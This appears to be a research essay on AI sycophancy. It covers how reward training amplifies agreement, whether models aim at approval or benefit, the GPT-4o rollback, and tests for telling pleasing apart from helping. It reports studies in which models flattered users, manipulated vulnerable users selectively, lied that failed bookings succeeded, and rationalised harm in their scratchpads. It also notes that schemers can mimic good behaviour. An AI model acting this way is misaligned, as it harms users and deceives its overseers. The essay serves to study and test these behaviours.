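| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. Community Alignment collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and a good part of the preference for agreement was a preference for agreeing with people who were right. This weakens the popular claim that raters simply like flattery. But a model rewarded for agreeing with thousands of users who were right may still learn only that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with the café owner with twenty seats whether or not the owner is right.

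### How training multiplies a preference

A preference of a few points sounds too weak to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns it into something larger. In the standard formulation, training looks for the model that earns the most reward without straying too far from the model it started with. The solution has a simple form:

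new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when training pushes harder. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average e^(β × reward) than its other answers.

Suppose every answer praising the bad café plan gets the same reward, and every warning gets a reward lower by *d*. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by e^(β*d*). This is Bayes' rule again, with reward in place of evidence. A model that used to praise 30% of bad plans will praise 54% of them if β*d* is 1, and 76% if β*d* is 2. For a model that used to praise 1%, the figures are 2.7% and 6.9%. If raters prefer the warning, *d* is negative and training makes praise rarer.

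The gap *d* comes from the raters' choices. A standard reward model scores answers so that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds of raters preferring one to the other. Averaging the log-odds over all pairs of one praising answer and one warning shows which side ends up ahead. The size of each preference matters as well as the number of wins. Suppose raters compare one praising answer with ten different warnings. They prefer the praise to nine of them, but only by 60 to 40. The tenth warning sets out the division in a single line, and raters prefer it to the praise by 99 to 1. The average is (9 × ln 1.5 − ln 99) / 10, or about −0.09, so the warnings end up slightly ahead even though raters preferred the praise in nine of the ten comparisons.

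Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Shapira and colleagues then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies. As the number of replies grew, it picked agreement more often on the questions where agreement had the higher average, and less often on the rest. The same training can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic about one thing and less so about another, which may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues got such mixed results.

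Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's 23.4 points for invalid moral claims fit this, since its voters ask their own questions. But Arena differs from the other two datasets in many other ways, and across all claims its voters favor agreement less than Anthropic's crowdworkers do. If the conjecture is right, the café owner's thumbs-up is a worse training signal than a stranger's rating.

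Replacing the human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". For each of 20 such values, the team trained one version of a small Llama model under rules that favoured the value and another under rules that favoured its opposite. In all 20 pairs, the first version agreed inappropriately more often, by 3 points on average and by 6 for supportiveness. The team had picked these values because a judge seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, someone who writes "be supportive" in a grading rule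 probably wants to benefit the user, and the model may learn to agree anyway.

A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the simplified café case, this penalty is exactly *d*, and the model still praises 30% of bad plans, as it did at the start. The method needs a detector that recognises bad plans during training, and praise keeps its advantage wherever the detector misses a flaw.

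### From rewarded answers to goals

Training rewards a model's answers, and different goals can produce the same answer. An essay from December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes how to predict a model's goals from the behaviour that training rewards. A model contains many computations that influence what it does. Some are habits, such as opening with a compliment. Others work like motives, favouring whatever the model believes will lead to a certain outcome. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that contributed to an answer if it earns a high reward and weakens them if it earns a low one. Over many rounds, the computations that keep causing well-rewarded behaviour gain influence over what the model does, and the others lose it.

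We can predict how a motive will fare in training by asking what a competent system with that motive would do there and how much reward it would earn. The essay uses motives to predict what a model will do, without claiming that the network contains anything resembling a motive. This is close to Dennett's view.

Suppose training includes 100 café plans, 90 good and 10 bad. The model either praises a plan or warns against it, and it gets a point if the rater prefers that answer. Raters prefer praise for all the good plans and a warning for six of the bad ones. They prefer praise for the other four because finding the flaw takes arithmetic that they don't do. These numbers are invented, though four in ten is within the range that Shapira and colleagues found for factual questions.

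| What the model pursues | Points from good plans | Points from bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the informed owner would want | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Praising every plan | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| The rater's approval | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Honest advice scores higher than flattering everybody, and seeking the rater's approval scores higher than either. The approval goal gains its four points entirely from flaws that raters missed. This can happen even if raters don't favour flattery, because any rater mistake that the model can predict gives the approval goal an advantage. For example, if raters marked down praise for sound but unconventional plans, a model that aimed at their approval would criticise those plans.

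Aiming at approval earns a higher score only if the model can predict which bad plans will fool the raters. If it can't, the best it can do for approval is to warn every time. It then scores 96, the same as a model that aims to benefit the user, so training favors neither goal. Developers usually tell a model nothing about the person who will rate it, but it can use the plan itself as a clue, since raters are more likely to miss a flaw that takes three steps to find. When the ratings come from users, the model can also find clues in the whole conversation.

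Even a perfect score in training wouldn't show that a model aims at approval. According to the essay, a schemer that wants power later could behave just as well, and so could a model with a mix of narrower motives. For the café plans, those motives might be a wish to help and a tendency to play down any flaw that is tedious to explain.

The essay gives several reasons not to bet on one of the perfect scorers, because reward is not the only thing that shapes a model's motives. Models begin by imitating human writing, and much of their later behaviour stays close to it. It is hard to say how far this favours benefit, because people have written a lot of honest advice and a lot of flattery. Training also stops well short of the optimum. A model that never praises an impossible seating plan during training cannot learn that praise would have scored. Developers can also make the motive they intend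 very salient, for instance by describing it in documents that the model learns from, so that "helpful assistant" is a role the model can already play.

Training could also preserve a wish to help, alongside a few weaker tendencies. The wish to help is enough for 96 points, and the weaker tendencies could add the other four. An assistant like that would mostly be trying to help but would share its raters' blind spots.

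When an honest answer gets a poor score, training might instead change the model's beliefs and leave its motive alone, a possibility raised in a footnote to the essay. The footnote's example is a coding model that comes to think its developers wanted it to cheat on faulty tests. An assistant might similarly come to believe that new café owners need encouragement, and so praise the bad plan in order to help. If someone convinced it that praise leads owners to lose their savings, it should stop, whereas an assistant that wanted a good rating would have no reason to.

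This approach works less well if the order of events in training matters a great deal. If raters happened to catch a model flattering early on, it might stop permanently and never learn when flattery would have been rewarded. The essay calls this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and accepts that the selection model would then be of little use for predicting motives.

### The GPT-4o update

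After reinforcement learning, the developers select again by testing the finished model and deciding whether to release it. The essay points out that this can work against a motive that training favoured, since the developers can offer the model a reward for bad behaviour and see whether it takes it. In April 2025, however, both the training and the release decision favoured approval.

The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used it. These mostly measure whether people like a model. None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. The hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it either,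 as some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not performing as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings should be an improvement, because three days is too short for most people to find out whether a flattering model's advice was any good, but they still measure satisfaction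 rather than benefit.

The episode fits the selection model well, because the developer rewarded approval more and behaviour that wins approval became more common. It is weaker as proof that the first caused the second, since several things changed at once and OpenAI wrote only that each "may have played a part". Neither account reports training the same model without the clicks, which would help isolate their effect.

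The episode is even weaker evidence about the model's motive. The clicks would have strengthened a wish for approval, but they would also have strengthened a habit of gushing or a belief that people do better with encouragement. OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", which implies that the model didn't mean what it said, but the company gave no evidence for that. The Sunday-night fix reduced much of the harm with new instructions and no retraining. This is some evidence of a habit or a mistaken belief about what users want, since either might well give way to an instruction. But a model that wanted approval might also follow the instruction, taking it as a sign of what its judges now liked.

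### A model that learned whom to please

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported a more controlled version of the experiment with simulated users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In most scenarios, a copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

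The conversations were of four kinds. People with problems such as drinking or gambling talked to a therapy chatbot, and some wanted to be told to continue. Others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. Some asked political questions that revealed their own views. The rest wanted to book something, such as a flight or a hotel, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see that it had.

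At first the model behaved well in almost all of these, though it gave some bad advice about harmful actions and fairly often agreed with users' political views. Within a few rounds it was encouraging people to drink and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views. The same thing happened with larger models in Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

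All the simulated users in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made most users sensible enough to rate good advice highly, and left a vulnerable minority who rewarded the model for encouraging their worst impulses. The model received notes that hinted at which kind of user it was talking to. For example, a vulnerable user might depend heavily on the chatbot's advice, while a sensible one made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the researchers changed only a user's character traits, and the advice reversed. The targeting also appeared when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

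This selectivity is much better evidence of an approval goal than uniform flattery would be. A model that encouraged everyone might be aiming at approval, but it might equally have a habit of encouraging people, or lack the information that the behaviour was harmful. A habit or a gap in knowledge should affect both kinds of user alike. Here the model gave the sensible users good advice, so it had the information. The two groups differed in whether they would reward bad advice. The user's interests can't explain the difference either, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice without question needs the warning more.

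Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an assistant talks to two users who have the same problem, but only one of them will reward encouragement. An assistant that seeks approval encourages only that user with probability 0.6, and encourages both with probability 0.2 because it sometimes fails to tell them apart. An assistant that encourages out of habit encourages only that user with probability 0.05 and both with probability 0.8. If the assistant encourages both, the evidence favours habit by 4 to 1. If it encourages only the user who will reward it, the evidence favours approval seeking by 12 to 1.

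A simpler explanation is that the model learned a rule like "if the notes describe a dependent person, encourage them" and had no further aim. Williams and colleagues themselves compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. The two explanations predict different responses to a dependent user who badly wants to quit drinking and will give a high rating to anyone who is firm about it. A model that seeks approval should be firm, while one that follows the rule should encourage the user to drink.

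The researchers also gave the model a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and only rarely stated a harmful aim. Taken literally, this suggests that the model aimed at the user's benefit but had terrible beliefs about what is good for people. But it reached those beliefs only about the users who would reward the advice, so the beliefs themselves seem to follow approval. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an answer, so the scratchpad can't settle whether the model aimed at approval or benefit.

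Ordinary checks mostly missed the change. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed in many cases, and didn't change at all for the model that targeted 2% of users. Someone who read 100 random conversations with that model would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of their trips. This resembles Cotra's fear that a penalised financial adviser might just get better at hiding things.

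No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of the simulated users vulnerable. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to give such ratings, which is plausible. It is less certain that real users' ratings would be consistent enough for a model to learn from.

### Later experiments with the same scenarios

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these scenarios and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users would reward bad behaviour. The paper measured selectivity by how much more harmful a model's replies were to those users than to the others.

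Selective exploitation appeared again, but not in every model, and the effect of model size depended on the scenario. In the therapy conversations, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and selectivity). They exploited them more when users asked a general chatbot for advice about trying something harmful (+0.81) or asked political questions (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy one, step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The correlations came close to those for therapy only when the susceptible users also stopped writing in a way that noticeably sought validation. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution and are also better at noticing which users want validation.

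Safety training made a large difference in the therapy setting. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that lacked it became as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues explain this much as the selection essay would: their training method reinforces only what a model already tends to say, and safety training had made harmful replies too rare to come up. Williams and colleagues had picked the highest-rated replies from a much larger pool, which made a rare harmful reply more likely to be selected. But the protection was hard to predict. Three models of different sizes began with no measurable selectivity, and one of them later overtook the smallest models.

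Good behaviour in these experiments doesn't prove that a model aims at the user's benefit either. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings, so a model could please a vulnerable user without harming them. The larger models in the therapy conversations may have aimed at the user's benefit, or they may have found an easier way to win approval. We also don't know whether the pattern continues in today's leading models, which have far more than 14 billion parameters.

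### Choosing the starting odds

None of this work gives a number for the prior, but we can use it to judge which assistants deserve more suspicion. Suppose one assistant's training relied heavily on clicks from the people asking the questions, it had access to notes about each of them, and its developer judged it by how much people used it. Another learned mostly from specialists who checked the sums, and its developer tested it for sycophancy before release. Someone might reasonably start with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of approval for the first and 4 to 1 in favor of benefit for the second.

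If both assistants flatter the owner of the bad café plan, the odds that each aims at approval rise by a factor of 8, as in the earlier example. They reach 24 to 1 for the assistant trained on clicks, past the earlier threshold of 20 to 1, but only 2 to 1 for the one trained by specialists. If both give a frank answer instead, the odds that each aims at benefit are 1.5 to 1 for the assistant trained on clicks and 18 to 1 for the one trained by specialists.

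The odds that an assistant aims at approval may also differ by subject. Raters can check whether a program runs more easily than whether a marriage is worth saving, so aiming at approval can earn more extra reward in relationship advice than in code. People outside the company also seldom know what went into the reward. OpenAI, for example, explained the role of thumbs-up clicks in a GPT-4o update only after withdrawing it. Without this information, it is hard to justify starting far from even odds, and nearly all the evidence must come from how the assistant responds when pleasing the user and helping them require different answers.

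## Finding cases where pleasing and helping differ

The bad café plan can shift the odds on whether an assistant aims at approval or benefit only if the two differ in this case. Café owners must like the praise better than the warning when they read it, but benefit more from the warning. A tester can check both conditions before showing the plan to any assistant. The check is worthwhile because approval and benefit don't always differ where people expect.

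### Building a case and checking it

For the café, the tester could write two replies, one that praises the plan and one that points out that the seats can't hold the customers. The replies should otherwise match, including in length, politeness and confidence, because people may mark a reply down merely for being short or cold. The tester then gives each reply to a different group of people who are planning a small business and asks for a rating straight away, to measure approval.

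Benefit has to be measured separately from approval. If the same survey also asked whether the advice was honest, the answers would mostly reflect approval again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had merely echoed their views. Since "benefit" here means what the owner would want if informed, the tester can take a third group through the arithmetic and ask which reply they would rather have had. For advice that takes longer to show its effects, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest looking at delayed outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal and more accurate beliefs. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their well-being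 did not improve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that owners rate the praise 4.3 out of 5 on average and the warning 3.7, and that 94 out of 100 people who have seen the division would have wanted the warning. The two measures rank the replies in opposite orders, so the case is divergent. Now suppose the plan's only weakness is a dull name for the café. Owners again prefer the praise, by 4.3 to 3.7, but people who know all about café names are evenly split on whether the criticism was worth having. An assistant that aims at benefit could just as well praise that plan, so the praise is little evidence of its goal. A case can also fail to separate the two goals because owners prefer the warning, since an assistant with either goal would then be expected to give it.

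How clearly a case separates pleasing from helping depends on how many owners prefer praise, which an average can obscure. If 95 owners in 100 prefer it, an approval-seeking assistant has a clear reason to give it. If only 55 do, the assistant gains little by praising a stranger's plan and would do better to look for clues about which response that owner prefers.

Some replies that look like flattery may also be good for the user. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users complained about flattery, but people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation and found it supportive. A tester who counted every comforting reply as a failure would misjudge some of these conversations. But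 a user who says that affirmation helped is also expressing approval, and could sincerely say so on the way to a bad decision, so the tester still needs to check separately whether the user benefited.

### What the standard tests isolate

Most published tests of sycophancy don't measure approval. They assume that people like agreement and check whether the assistant agrees with them. Their strength is that the tester sends two versions of a prompt that differ in one respect, so any consistent change in the answers must come from that difference.

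In the simplest kind of case, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." A tester also asks the question without the suggestion. If the assistant answers Canberra without the suggestion and Sydney with it, the user's stated belief changed its answer. Questions that the assistant gets wrong both times can't show this effect.

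In a pushback test, the user asks "Are you sure?" after the assistant has answered. The user offers no reason or alternative, so the test isolates the effect of the user's doubt. Naveed and Fain tested their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with both wrong suggestions and "Are you sure?". Wrong suggestions led the version told to judge claims on their merits to change its answer incorrectly in 3.0% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the most sycophantic version. With "Are you sure?", the rates ranged from 4.2% to 15.4%.

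These effects are small compared with the accuracy gap described earlier, between 81.9% for the merits-first version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found that gap by combining the two tests, with a user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. On a general knowledge test with no user opinions in it, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions had barely changed which questions the model could answer, but they had changed whether it kept its answers when the user argued. Asking "Are you sure?" only once would have revealed little of this difference.

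Authorship tests measure how the user's stake in a piece of work affects the assistant's feedback. The assistant gives feedback on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without a remark from the user. The table gives Naveed and Fain's results as the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback was more positive with the remark. If the remark had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

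| The user's remark | No extra instructions | Told to judge on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The user's opinion of the work changed the feedback more than authorship did. Even the merits-first version nearly always became harsher when the user disliked the piece. The percentages measure how often the feedback shifted, not how far, so a slightly warmer opening counts as much as a complete reversal. The test shows that the assistant's feedback follows what the user would like to hear. It doesn't show whether the user was worse off as a result, because that depends on whether the work deserved praise or criticism.

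Moral questions seldom have an answer that a tester can look up, so researchers use verdicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. If readers blamed the poster and the assistant clears them, it has taken the user's side against the consensus. Another test relies less on that consensus, because it checks whether the assistant clears both parties to the same quarrel. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 quarrels in which readers had sided with the poster, each paired with a retelling from the other party's point of view. The version of the assistant without instructions cleared both parties in 24.6% of these pairs, the merits-first version in 19.4% and the most sycophantic version in 62.7%. Both people in a quarrel are sometimes blameless, but an assistant that clears both in most cases is siding with whoever is talking.

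The café plan combines several of these factors, since the owner wrote it, likes it and is mistaken about the seats. A tester can separate them by changing who is asking. The user can say that a stranger wrote the plan and wants them to invest £30,000 in it. The calculation is the same, but this user will probably be glad to hear about the seats. If the assistant mentions the problem to the investor but not to the owner, it could evidently do the calculation, and the relevant difference is who would welcome the result. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study found this method on their own. One gave ChatGPT weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and others posed as a different person.

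### Agreeing with a position, pleasing a person

These are all called tests of sycophancy, but an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the assistant responds to the user's position (a claim or opinion) or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through things like framing, tone and omission. They divided positions further into verifiable and subjective ones, and responses to a person into those about traits and those about emotions. The table applies this taxonomy to the café and gives the number of papers that covered each kind.

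| What the assistant responds to | Openly | By implication |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable position | Confirms that twenty seats are enough (44 papers) | Writes the marketing calendar and never mentions the seats (11) |
| A subjective position | Agrees that owning a café beats a salaried job (30) | Lists only the attractions of owning a café (16) |
| The person's traits | Praises the owner's head for business (12) | Holds the plan to a lower standard because the owner is a beginner (1) |
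| The person's emotions | Calls the owner's anger at a cautious bank justified (11) | Leaves the seats out to spare the owner's feelings (5) |

Silence about the seats can be described either as accepting a false claim or as avoiding upsetting someone, and the transcript may not show which description is better. This is a good reason to prefer tests that make the assistant commit itself, such as asking it directly whether the plan can reach 400 customers a day.

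The distinction between position and person also affects which cases separate pleasing from helping. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and others that separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think better of the chatbot, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If that holds more widely, much of the approval comes from how an assistant treats the person, and much of the harm from what it does with their position. An assistant could then get most of the approval by being kind to the café owner and still tell them about the seats. A tester who wants a case that clearly separates pleasing from helping should therefore compare a warm reply that contains the warning with a warm reply that doesn't, because comparing a warm reply with a cold one would mostly measure warmth.

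The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing in responses to requests for advice. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and I see no reason to doubt them.

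A developer can train a model to hold its ground on facts while it still soothes people who ask about their marriages. We therefore can't tell from a good score on one kind of case whether the model aims at the user's approval or the user's benefit in other kinds.

Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, their individual ratings matched poorly (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Deferring to a position scored about the same whether the assistant did it openly (1.13) or by implication (1.20). Pleasing the person scored 1.15 when open but a near-neutral 0.14 when implied. Many experts might therefore not call it sycophancy if an assistant went easy on the café owner to protect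 their feelings, but it would still be a case where pleasing and helping differ if the owner lost their savings.

### Asking whether one was in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues went further than most tests by measuring how agreement affected people as well as how often models agreed. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, most of which developers have since replaced. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another model then judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do.

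The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which the paper's figures show means 49 percentage points more. On the advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and a caption gives each model's result as its difference from that 39%. The average difference was 48, so the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans did. If the 48 were a relative increase, the models would have affirmed the user only about 58% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the chart in percentage points, with the models ranging from 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

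The Reddit posts confirm that the 49% is a difference in percentage points. Humans affirmed 0% of these posters, because the researchers had picked posts with that verdict, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero as a ratio. The models affirmed 51%. Stanford, where most of the team works, describes the 49% as an average over the advice questions and the Reddit posts (Stanford, 2026), and the average of 48 and 51 is about that. For the harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%, with no human figure for comparison.

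Two details make these rates less dramatic. First, for the advice questions and the harmful actions, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the action. For the typical model, that left 885 replies to the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 to the 6,560 harmful statements. So the 87% covers only replies that took a side, which models did less than a third of the time. Second, the 0% on Reddit is the community's verdict, and individual readers may well have sympathised with some of the posters.

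This evidence doesn't show that agreement hurts anyone. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it does in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers who had condemned it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies moved people's answers on seven-point scales.

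| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The same people preferred the sycophantic reply and became less willing to apologise or put things right. They also had more trust in the competence and integrity of its source. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

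Tone does not seem to explain the effect on people's judgement. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and half neutral, but tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the sycophantic reply influenced them about equally either way.

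The experiments measure approval well, but their evidence about benefit is less certain, especially for the real conflicts. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had already judged the participant to be at fault, so a reply that made participants surer of themselves probably left them with a worse picture of the situation. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and talking them into apologising would not have helped them. Repairing a relationship also benefits the other person, who isn't the user. Finally, everyone answered immediately, so the experiments measured only whether people intended to make amends, not what they later did.

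Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as implied support. Part of the gap could therefore come from the critical reply making people too hard on themselves. The imagined quarrels are better material for testing an assistant's goal, because the tester knows the verdict, has ratings of both kinds of reply, and can use dilemmas in which the person at fault would clearly want to know it.

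### When the less popular assistant did no measurable good

The two user studies by Naveed and Fain give reason not to assume that people dislike what is good for them, or that any assistant they like less must be more useful. Among the 200 people who discussed policy questions, the merits-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions.

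The 198 people in the email study wrote emails about receiving the wrong headphones and about a noisy neighbour. After getting feedback, those who had the merits-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those who had the version without instructions. Another model graded each email from 0 to 5, and the two groups' final scores differed by 0.03 points after adjusting for the first drafts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.18, so if candour improved the emails, it probably did so by less than a fifth of a point.

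The lower approval in the discussions did not come with a measured benefit in the emails. The accuracy figures are not evidence of such a benefit, because they come from a benchmark in which a simulated user argued for wrong answers. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they never measured accuracy, approval and benefit in the same conversations. Someone who had assumed that pleasing and helping differ in email feedback would have counted gentle feedback as evidence of approval-seeking, even though an assistant that aimed only at better emails had no measurable reason to be blunter.

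Candour could still be useful in other tasks. Most people can write a complaint about headphones without help, but frank advice can help far more when a flaw decides whether a café survives. The instructions also changed both how much the model agreed and how it spoke, so participants may have disliked how it spoke more than the disagreement.

Hall and Hart came closer to measuring both pleasing and helping in one conversation. Their experiment appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people chose a romantic or relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it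 again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one.

So people can separate "I liked it" from "I learned something", at least when a survey includes both questions. Including both is easy and worth copying. But feeling that one has learned something is still the user's own judgment, and a challenge naturally draws a longer reply because the person has to defend themselves. Neither that feeling nor a longer reply shows that anybody handled their relationship better afterwards. This is a promising example of pleasing and helping differing, and it would become a good one if someone asked the same people a few months later how things had turned out.

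### Ratings from real conversations

People in experiments have little at stake, so the ratings in Anthropic's study of disempowerment are valuable because they come from real conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably, except where they had visibly acted on what Claude gave them. Anthropic stresses that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of personal conversations. About 1 in 6,000 conversations showed signs of having distorted what someone did, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. At that rate, a service that handled six million conversations a day would have about a thousand such cases daily.

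The Decoder describes users who consulted Claude compulsively about medical, legal, family and work matters, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. One asked, "should I shower or eat first?" An assistant that promptly answers each such question will seem helpful every time, and a tester who rates only single answers won't see that the person has stopped deciding things for themselves. The tester has to judge the whole series of exchanges to find where pleasing and helping differ.

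The thumbs ratings directly measure approval from people with real problems. Sharma and colleagues used a model to estimate the potential for harm from the transcripts, and they could rarely find out what happened next. Each user also saw only one reply, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a misleading answer about their partner might have given one to a careful answer too. The ratings can suggest where to look for cases where pleasing and helping differ, but a tester still has to write the alternative reply and find out how people like it.

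The same limit applies to another figure from real use. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Pressure may have caused the difference, as the controlled tests would suggest. But people also push back more on subjects that matter to them, and Claude might be more sycophantic on those subjects even without pushback.

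### Newer models, and tests they can recognise

Developers now report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates that model about the same as Claude Opus 5 on user well-being, a broader category than sycophancy.

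An assistant that criticised everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of bad plans. Good plans don't show whether an assistant aims at approval or benefit, but they do expose one that criticises everything. A sensible test would include both kinds of plan, perhaps in equal numbers, and would give an assistant credit for warning about the seats only if it also leaves sound plans alone.

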